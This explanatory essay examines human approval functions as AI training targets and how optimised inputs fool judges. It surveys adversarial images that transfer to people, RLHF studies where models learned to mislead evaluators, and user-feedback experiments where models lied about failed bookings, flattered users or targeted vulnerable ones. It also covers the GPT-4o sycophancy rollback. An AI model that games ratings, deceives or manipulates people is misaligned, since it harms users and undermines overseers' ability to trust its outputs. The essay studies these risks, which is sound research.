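# Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs to a formally defined human approval function

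## Human approval as a function whose inputs a machine chooses

A human approval function maps each thing a particular person might see or undergo to the rating that person would then give. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the builders of a machine need a way to specify what they want it to do. Several proposals define good behaviour as behaviour that a specified person, the judge, would approve of. But a machine that pursues high ratings may also control what reaches the judge, and some of the things it could send would earn a high rating for a bad reason.

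Let X be the set of all possible inputs, where an input is everything the judge experiences before giving a verdict, including the text of a proposal, any accompanying pictures, and hours of reading without a meal. The approval function V assigns each input x a number V(x) between 0 and 1, the rating the judge would give after x. If the judge's answers vary from day to day, V(x) can be the average. Nearly all inputs in X will never occur, but V still has a value for them, just as there is a fact about how a bridge would respond to a load nobody has put on it. A maximiser is a system that searches X for the input with the highest V(x).

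An input x usually includes both the thing being judged, such as a plan, and the way it is presented to the judge. A machine can therefore raise V(x) by improving either the plan or its presentation. Because V returns a single number, V(x) alone is not enough to tell which one improved.

### Why use verdicts at all

The alternative is to write down what counts as good, and people are bad at this even in small cases. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes as simple to judge but hard to specify. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned the trick from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward a backflip, and got a clumsier one. The technical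 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), notes that for some tasks, such as steering a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it.

Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, had a broader use for verdicts in mind, an agent that takes whatever action its operator would rate highest on reflection. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he writes that the builder of such an agent need not choose a theory of rational decision, express human values as a utility function (a formula that scores every possible outcome), or fix the machine's initial probabilities in advance. If some theory of rational choice recommends a repugnant act, the operator will rate it low and the machine won't do it. The operator's judgment fills gaps that the builder could not, but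 only as long as that judgment is sound for the input at hand.

### The judge and the model of the judge

A person can't rate billions of inputs, so in practice engineers fit a model, V̂, that predicts the person's ratings. Christiano and Leike's team paid contractors to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds. A neural network predicted a reward for each moment of a clip. If A and B are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the model's probability that the contractor prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Training adjusted the network until these probabilities fitted the contractors' choices. The robot then learned to maximise V̂.

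V̂ has faults of its own. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding a single colon could make a language model acting as an examiner give high scores regardless of the answer's quality, a fault a human examiner is unlikely to share. Such faults can be corrected, at least in principle, by asking the human again. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh comparisons throughout training kept the machine from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), sorts the method's problems by whether they arise in collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the machine against it. Errors in V arise in collecting the feedback, so fitting the reward model better will not correct them.

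Even if V̂ equals V exactly, inputs that fool the human still win approval, and the machine can predict exactly which ones will. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Human raters, Yudkowsky writes, are "fallible, breakable, and manipulable", and their errors follow regular patterns, so the model that best predicts their answers also predicts their mistakes. The 2017 experiment modelled human error as a flat 10% chance that the contractor answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, so a maximiser can't exploit them as it can regular ones. Yudkowsky goes on to conclude that a powerful enough system maximising human ratings would kill the raters. That conclusion needs further premises about what such a system could do, but the narrower point about predicting mistakes does not.

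From here on, the object of interest is V itself.

### Inputs that turn up and inputs that a search turns up

A judge can do very well on ordinary tests and still be a poor target for a maximiser. Suppose X contains 10^12 inputs, of which a thousand, or one in every 10^9, are worthless. The judge rates each worthless input 1.0 and rates every other input fairly, never above 0.95. A test on a million random inputs would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including any worthless ones.

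Suppose a machine draws n inputs at random and keeps the one with the highest rating. Every bad input is rated higher than every fair one, so the machine keeps a bad input whenever the sample contains one. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^n.

| How the machine picks | Chance that the pick is worthless |
|---|---|
| One random draw | 1 in a billion |
| Best of 100 draws | about 1 in 10 million |
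| Best of 10^9 draws | about 63% |
| Highest-rated of all 10^12 | 100% |

The judge is the same in every row. The machine needs no wish to deceive, because sorting by rating is enough to produce the result. But the judge must rate the bad inputs above the best fair ones. If it had rated the bad inputs 0.9 and some fair input 0.95, the full maximiser would never have chosen a bad one. With one bad input instead of a thousand, the third row drops to about 0.1%, but the last row stays at 100%. Some proposals therefore limit the search instead of changing the judge.

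Recent experiments with learned scorers give evidence of a gap between ordinary inputs and those found by search. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied simulated robots whose planner generates candidate movements and favours those rated highly by a scorer trained on preferences. One scorer, for a task with a drawer, got 88% of the held-out comparisons right, but its scores on the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A test on ordinary inputs can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a scorer will perform on inputs found by search. Searching harder lowered the true return with a learned scorer on all but one task, whereas with a perfect scorer the return held steady or improved on all but one. These results concern V̂ and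 leave open how fast a human judge would degrade under the same treatment.

Training a commercial AI model is also a search of this kind, because it reinforces whatever scored well. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code, and reports no fix yet that holds up as models grow more capable. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Most of Rogero's cases involve automated coding tests, so they are better evidence about search than about human judges.

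### Four kinds of bad input

A manipulative input sways the judge through vanity, fear or loyalty, regardless of its merits. For example, a budget might come with a long, warm letter explaining that only a reader of rare insight will see its virtues. Christiano concedes on Arbital that when a machine learns from human reward signals, its actions will be optimised so that merely viewing them distorts the judge's evaluation, and he notes that some researchers take this to mean the scheme fails.

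A judge given an incomprehensible input does not know what is being proposed. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), imagines an AI that is working on futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is invented, and a judge who has no idea what it means might approve the proposal because it sounds expert. Byrnes's own worry is that a judge who cannot follow a plan cannot approve it even when it is useful.

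An overwhelming input may be clear sentence by sentence, but there is too much of it, it comes too fast, or the experience is so intense that the judge can no longer weigh anything. For example, a judge might have until six o'clock to rule on a 9,000-page contract with one ruinous clause on page 7,412. More time would help with the contract, but not with the invented physics.

The last kind is perceptually deceptive, meaning that the judge reasons well from a false appearance. In the 2017 work, OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, but it learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping. Asking the same evaluator again would have produced the same answer, so the remedy for a faulty V̂ would not have helped. The researchers instead changed the input by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that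 evaluators could judge depth.

Real inputs can mix these kinds, of course. A long contract can flatter.

### Adversarial is one thing, unfamiliar is another

An adversarial input is one that someone or something chose because it produces a verdict that the quality of the thing judged does not warrant. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the judge learned from or was tested on. An input can be either one without being the other. If a radiologist who learned on films from one make of scanner receives a film from another, the film is out-of-distribution, but no adversary chose it. A forged invoice that matches the last hundred genuine ones in everything but the bank account is adversarial but not out-of-distribution.

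Unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily harmful. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, when a robot's task was to open a window, most of the states it passed through lay outside the labelled data even without any search, and searching harder still improved the result. A rule that rejected every unfamiliar input would discard good inputs like these and still accept the forged invoice, which is familiar. Inputs do tend to be both unfamiliar and adversarial when a maximiser searches a very large X, because nobody has tested most of X and a high rating there may not reflect any real merit.

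### What makes a verdict meaningless?

The numerical example described a thousand inputs as worthless even though the judge rated them 1.0, which assumes a standard of value other than V. If V defines what is good, those inputs are the best things in X, and a machine that delivers one has done its job perfectly.

Hardly anyone would accept that. The natural objection is that the verdict on such an input is meaningless because the judge was drugged, dazzled, or looking at a hand in front of a camera. This objection seems to compare the verdict with something else, which we can call Q(x), the real quality of whatever x presents. An exclusion condition is a rule saying which inputs or verdicts do not count, and the obvious one is to ignore V(x) wherever it differs from Q(x). But a builder who could apply that rule would already have Q and would not need V. The definition is circular in the sense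 that only someone who already has the judgement being defined can use it. If the evaluator's verdict had defined success in the grasping experiment, there would have been nothing to fix. The engineers could see a fault because they knew, independently of the verdict, that the hand held nothing.

So the question is whether anyone can write an exclusion condition that keeps out the bad inputs and makes no use of Q.

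Some conditions on the inputs clearly don't depend on human approval. For example, a clerk could enforce a 500-word limit. But the limit may not keep out the bad inputs, since a short text can still flatter the reader.

Other conditions rely on only part of human judgement. A court can throw out a confession because the police beat it out of the suspect, without forming an opinion about guilt. Recognising a beating is easier than recognising guilt, and the rule uses the easier judgement to protect the harder one. By contrast, a court could not apply a rule excluding any evidence likely to lead the jury to the wrong verdict unless it already knew the right one. Christiano makes a related move on Arbital when he has the judge rate actions instead of entire futures. If one of two boxes holds a diamond, the judge need only work out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the machine knows,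 to rate the machine's choice between them. Rating a future that spans billions of years might require knowledge that humanity does not have.

A definition built on an easier part of the judgement avoids the circularity of the rule about Q, but the easier judgement is still a human verdict on an input that the machine may be choosing. A person who is being skilfully manipulated will answer no to the question "Is this message manipulating me?" In the example above, a screening question that caught 999 of the thousand bad inputs would still leave one, which is enough for a full maximiser. Anyone who proposes such a condition therefore has to explain how the judge can answer the easier question without answering the harder one, and why the answer should stay reliable on inputs that a search has picked out.

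## Images altered to change what people see

The most direct measurements of how people respond to inputs selected by a search come from vision research. An experimenter can alter a photograph of a dog and count how often people stop reporting a dog. People only have to name a category, which is simpler than giving a rating, and the experimenter knows independently of their answers what was in front of the camera.

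### A neural network as a stand-in for the viewer

The method comes from attacks on image classifiers, neural networks that turn an image into a probability for each category on a fixed list. A classifier receives a photograph as a row of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Changing any one of them shifts the probabilities slightly. Anyone who has the network's internal weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each number to raise the probability of "cat". The attacker moves all the numbers a small step in those directions, recomputes the gradient for the new image, and repeats, often hundreds of times. The total change from the original is called the perturbation. A targeted perturbation pushes the image towards a chosen category, while an untargeted one only pushes it away from the correct category.

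With enough steps this could turn the photograph into a different picture, so the attacker sets a perturbation budget, ε, the largest total change allowed. Whenever a step goes over budget, the computer pulls the image back to the nearest one within it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, write one step of the untargeted version as

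δₖ₊₁ = Proj_ε( δₖ + η ∇L( f(x + δₖ), y ) )

Here x is the original photograph, y its correct category, f the network, δₖ the perturbation after k steps, and η the step size. L measures how poorly the network's output matches the label y, ∇L is its gradient, and Proj_ε pulls the perturbation back within the limit ε. For a targeted perturbation, y is the category the attacker wants, and each step goes in the opposite direction, to reduce L.

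Two kinds of budget are common. One caps the change to any single number, so with a budget of 8, often written 8/255, each number can change by at most 8 levels. The other caps an overall distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo worked with images of 150,528 numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, two images can be at most about 388 apart, two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people's reports are robust to random noise up to a distance of about 30. A distance of 30 spread evenly across the image would change each number by roughly 20 levels out of 255.

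Nobody can compute a gradient for a brain, so the experiments depend on transfer, meaning that a perturbation built against one network often works on another with a different design or different training data. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which images that fooled five networks at once were more likely to fool a sixth. Here a person takes the place of the sixth network. The networks serve as V̂, the model of the judge, and the experiments test how well V̂ can be used to find the weak points of V.

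### From a flash to a longer look

Elsayed and colleagues built their perturbations against ten networks together. To some of the networks they added a first layer that blurred the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 milliseconds at a time (71 in some sessions), followed each with a burst of high-contrast patterns, and asked people to choose between two answers, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbation budget was 32 levels, enough for people to notice something wrong with the image. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of disturbance the same but misaligned it with the picture.

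People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, and estimates the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. In some of Elsayed and colleagues' trials, neither answer was right, for example when an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" appeared in a cat-or-dog session. People chose the targeted animal more often than chance in these trials, so the perturbations did more than degrade the images.

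Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and cut the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a member of some category. They ran three such experiments, each with about 390 people. In one, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. At a budget of 2, people in this experiment chose the version perturbed towards the named category 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the images chose it 85% of the time.

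The effect is real, but it is a slight bias on a question with no right answer. People made few mistakes, even at a budget of 16, when the same team asked them what a single altered image showed. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both studies, nonetheless treats the result as a warning about targeted manipulation, because if a crude stand-in can bias people at all, a better one might do much more.

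Results from forced-choice experiments need careful interpretation. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate how a machine would label images designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that much of the agreement came from educated guesses, based on features such as colour and on the few answers offered, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for these. This objection applies less to the omelette experiment, because people answered differently about the same pair of images depending on which category the question named.

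### Robust networks and much larger effects

The large effects came from changing the stand-in. Adversarial training attacks a network while it is being trained and teaches it to keep the original label on each attacked image. Networks trained this way are called robust, and altering their labels usually takes a larger and more structured change to the image. The same contrast appears in networks that predict brain activity. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that even the smallest perturbations tested shifted the predictions of standard networks considerably, while those of robust networks were much more stable.

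Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used standard and robust networks to alter photographs of animals. They recruited 119 people online, showed each image for 200 milliseconds, and offered nine categories, including dog, frog, crab and insect. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect on people. With a robust network and an overall distance of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbation aimed at another category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same distance limit, had no effect.

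In follow-up tests, the first of these effects hardly changed as viewing time rose from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a flash as brief as Elsayed and colleagues', although 800 milliseconds is still too short for a careful look. It took about twice as large a perturbation to disrupt people as much as the network. The paper calls these nearby images "wormholes" because a small change to a picture of a dog can lead people to report seeing a crab.

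Two studies from 2025 extend the method, one to activity in the brain and the other to particular people. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in three macaques' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they showed a monkey thousands of photographs, and overnight they fitted a robust network to the responses at about ten recording sites. They used the network to design perturbations to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others, and tested them the next day.

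At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second, and the altered ones averaged 514. Across the experiments, the intended change was about two and a half times the unintended one, though the measured effects were smaller than the network predicted. The alterations were nearly invisible to the researchers, who suggest that many states of this brain area may accompany the same conscious percept. They speculate that the changes could still reach regions such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, but they did not test behaviour. An approval function records what the judge reports, so unusual neural activity matters only if the rating changes too.

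In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made new images instead of altering photographs. They made some by steering an image generator towards pictures that one network would label "3" and another "7". They then collected 116,715 judgements from 246 people, all on images of handwritten digits. In nearly 80% of cases, the images drew people's answers towards one or both of the intended digits.

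The team next fitted a separate network to each of 18 people, using about 500 of that person's answers. For pairs of these people, it made images meant to look like one digit to the first person and another to the second. The two people chose the two intended digits, in either order, only about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. When they did, each person chose the digit meant for them about 12 points more often than before. These are small gains on an easy task, but they are early evidence that a few hundred answers are enough to start tailoring inputs to a particular person. This is relevant to proposals that define good behaviour by human approval, which often specify a particular judge.

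### How good are today's stand-ins?

The best evidence so far on how far a search can rely on these networks comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested all six pairs of four of the strongest robust classifiers. For each pair, they searched an image generator's output for pictures that one network rated as very likely to be, say, a lion and the other as very likely to be a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then judged the images with no time limit, choosing between the two labels and saying how sure they were. Each image got ten judgements, 10,080 in all.

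Each person's answer matched the majority view of the other nine viewers about 85 to 87% of the time. On the images built to target it, each of the four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is chance level. The networks did no better when the ten viewers were unanimous or said they were certain.

The average had to be 50%, because the two networks always give opposite answers and a person can agree with only one of them. The useful finding is that no network stood out. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, if one of the four had matched human categories, it would have scored about 86 to 88%. Seventeen other robust networks, which the search had not targeted, did better than the four. They matched people 61 to 73% of the time on the same images, still well below the agreement among people.

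Robust networks work well for Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo but badly for Reznik and colleagues because the two groups searched at different distances from real photographs. Adversarial training constrains a network only within a set distance of its training images. Further away, it doesn't directly determine where one category ends and another begins. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo allowed changes well beyond the distance used in training, but their altered images were still close to photographs compared with how far apart images can be. Reznik and colleagues let their search reach any image the generator could produce.

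This is a real obstacle for a machine looking for images that mislead people. If it used one of these networks as its only guide and searched far from ordinary photographs, it would mostly find the network's own mistakes, and the network's confidence wouldn't indicate which of the two things people would see. The machine could easily reduce the problem by staying close to photographs, where the 60% success rate applies. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, five of them would include at least one success about 99% of the time. It could also check its candidates against networks it had not searched with, or show them to people and keep the ones that worked. The result limits only a machine that has to rely on V̂, not the full maximiser of the previous section, which searches V itself.

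The 85% agreement among people also doesn't show that human vision is free of such faults, because no search in this experiment targeted a person. The networks did worst on images that a search had aimed at them and better on images aimed at other networks. Reznik and colleagues raise the possibility that individual viewers have their own weak points, which nobody has found because it is so difficult to target one observer directly.

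### Was the viewer fooled, or did the picture change?

Calling any of these images adversarial means judging that the viewer's report was wrong. Elsayed and colleagues note that if a mistake meant disagreeing with human judgement, fooling a human would be impossible by definition. They therefore use the label people gave to the unaltered photograph as the right answer. They argue that the perturbations were small enough that viewers with no time limit generally still saw the original category, so viewers who saw the image only briefly had been fooled.

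This is a fairly good exclusion condition. It excludes any report that the viewer would retract after looking at the picture for as long as they liked. Applying it requires a clock and a second report from the viewer, and nobody else has to know what the picture shows. There is also reason to trust the second report over the first, because the eye has gathered more information from the same pixels.

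Even so, a longer look did not remove the whole effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-or-dog task with no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The perturbations may have hidden useful parts of the picture. A harder problem arises when people judge an image the same way after a careful look as they did at a glance. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better source of truth than human labelling.

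Some altered images do change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined 2,629 altered images that had defeated their best robust classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and each colour value could change by at most 8 levels. Three people and the language model GPT-4 labelled the images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those, most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, which suggests that the picture clearly seemed to show something else. The exact proportion is uncertain because all three raters belonged to the research team, but their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals.

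Suppose a photograph of a horse has been altered until everyone who studies it sees a dog. "Dog" is the wrong answer to what stood in front of the camera, but it may be the right answer to what the picture now shows, just as "5" is the right reading of a handwritten 3 once someone has added the strokes that make it a 5. With a photograph, people can answer these two questions separately. An approval function has nothing that corresponds to the animal in front of the camera, so if an altered plan still wins approval after careful study, there is no earlier label to appeal to.

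### A fixed distance, by decree

Benchmarks for image classifiers use the budget, the limit on how much an image can be altered, to determine the correct label. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks robust networks on a public leaderboard, uses limits "chosen such that the true label should stay the same". An image altered within the limit keeps its original label, and a network that gives it a different label is marked wrong, whatever people would say about the picture. The rule is precise, and it isn't circular because it needs no new human judgements, but it can be wrong.

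Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, challenges the usual perturbation limit of 8 levels. The note mainly documents a bug in another team's attack that let perturbations grow to as much as 20 times that limit. But Fort also found that successful attacks within the limit against a strong version of the defence often changed what people saw too. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience altered pictures of a house and the sea, with a short list of possible answers. The audience mostly saw a road and a mountain, as the network did. Two pictures and an informal poll are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues' images support the same conclusion.

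*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that, at this budget, viewers could still tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered. But they could notice an alteration without knowing what the picture showed before it.

A smaller limit would allow fewer alterations that change what people see, but it would also cover fewer of the harmless ones a network should ignore. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that a large limit can make a classifier miss real changes. They took a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to keep its label under any change of up to two fifths of the full brightness range. Within that limit, they altered images so that people read a different digit, but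 the classifier kept the old label, as guaranteed. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a better measure of distance, one on which a 3 is always closer to every other 3 than to any 5, is as hard as the original task of labelling images the way people do. Given such a measure and one labelled example of each digit, anyone could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. The measure would therefore already contain the human judgement it was supposed to protect, which is a mathematical version of the circularity described in the previous section.

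Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, objects that judgements of value lack even a crude measure of distance. Adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right label for each changed example. For images, a limit on how far the image may change supplies both. Dai asks what the list would be when the attacker is a superintelligence optimising the whole universe. A situation close to a good one by some measure also isn't necessarily good, since two medical plans can differ by a single decimal point and one of them can kill the patient.

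The alternative is to ask people about each new case. Dai points out that this would be slow and expensive, and also dangerous if human values have adversarial examples. The wormhole images make that more plausible, but they are only suggestive, because naming an animal after a fifth of a second is very different from evaluating a plan. Experiments with text are closer to that task. People who meet something strange can also discuss it, take measurements and try things out, which for a judge of plans is the closest equivalent to a longer look. Philosophers have proposed defining value by the judgments of someone in roughly these favourable conditions. But a machine could keep choosing what the judge reads throughout the deliberation, whereas a picture stays the same while the viewer studies it.

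## Text optimised to win human approval

Companies train chatbots much as OpenAI and DeepMind trained the backflipping robot, with a reward model that predicts people's ratings. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For text, raters read arguments, advice and programs and decide whether to accept them.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's work harder for people to judge accurately. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct,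 and could run it on test cases of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which outputs came from the trained model.

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the passages and 14 for the programs because people accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
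|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the passages both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones. The training raised scores from a stand-in rather than from these evaluators, but the effect carried over to them, as it had with the altered images.

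An answer key determined what counted as an error. For the programs, the key was a set of tests, about 34 per problem. For the passages, it was the answers settled on by three to five readers with no time limit, so it too rests on human judgment, from more people with more time. The three-minute limit matters a good deal because an average passage ran to about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and someone reading at an ordinary speed would cover roughly a fifth of that.

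The study also has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given any of the story. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, only to sound correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

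Chandna and colleagues reran one of the passage settings with a newer model and gave the full story to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately. The critics reply that the paper does not mention this. Their rerun did not repeat the tests on people.

The criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It weakens the finding about the evaluators less, because they did have the passage and still accepted wrong answers far more often from one model than from the other. The rerun suggests that when a model can find the right answer, giving it is the easier way to score well. If so, the danger is greatest on questions where the model doesn't know the answer or the scorer can't check it.

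### Training on users' reactions

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the risk is more established for feedback from a product's users than from paid raters. Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, including therapy-style chat and a booking service whose tool kept failing. Another language model played the users and supplied the ratings, so the experiment shows the effect of training on exploitable approval but not how many real people would give such approval.

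When every simulated user was exploitable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The models encouraged drug use and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The team then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behave harmfully towards them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) barely detected the change. When the team used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the harm fell in some settings, but in the booking service the model switched from lying to subtler steering.

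The experimenters could call these approvals mistaken because they had built the harm into the scenarios. Their result matters for any definition of good behaviour that relies on one particular judge's approval, because that judge could be one of the 2%. Averages over many users obscure this group, and the other users' good sense does not protect a judge who belongs to it.

Meta tested a milder form of this optimisation on real users, who can attach a heart to a chatbot message and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to those predictions. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one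 by 28%. Helpfulness scores, from a separate model fitted to trained annotators' judgments, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

The most heavily trained version also kept saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Users often show approval by leaving a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and training had led the model to associate goodbyes with hearts. Staff who read the transcripts spotted this easily.

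### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

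Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and went ahead, finishing the release on Friday 25 April. After two days of watching early use and internal signals, staff concluded that the behaviour was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

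The post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures, and the company made several changes at once, so the incident can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Meta's test is better evidence on that point because only one weight differed between versions.

The standard here was expert review. Two groups had judged the same model differently, and OpenAI sided first with the larger group and then with the smaller one. Besides the testers' taste, OpenAI could rely on its published guidelines for model behaviour, which already discouraged sycophancy. That guidance is a usable exclusion condition, written in advance and without reference to any particular answer, but someone still has to judge how much agreement is too much.

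Two later experiments, with 1,604 people in total, help explain why the trial users were content. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report them in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where voters on an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. In both experiments, people rated the flattering advice about 9% higher in quality. In the imagined disputes, those who received it were 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 28% less willing to make amends than those who received the other reply. In the real conflicts, the differences were 25% and 10%.

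The standard was the forum's verdict, which is a crowd's opinion rather than an established correct answer. The real conflicts had no forum verdict, so the only standard for them was a consensus about similar disputes.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for later regret by using automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those flagged as moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average.

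In about 50 cases, users had sent personal messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In another 50 or so, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as conspiracies against them, and had often acted on them. Most still believed the falsehoods. The method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so it will have missed some, and the people who were most thoroughly misled were the least likely to say so.

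### Persuasion and accuracy

Experiments on political persuasion keep the proposal fixed and change only the argument for it, so any rise in agreement comes from the presentation.

The largest of them is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nineteen language models talked with 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Across conditions, their ratings moved an average of 9.4 points further than those of a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive.

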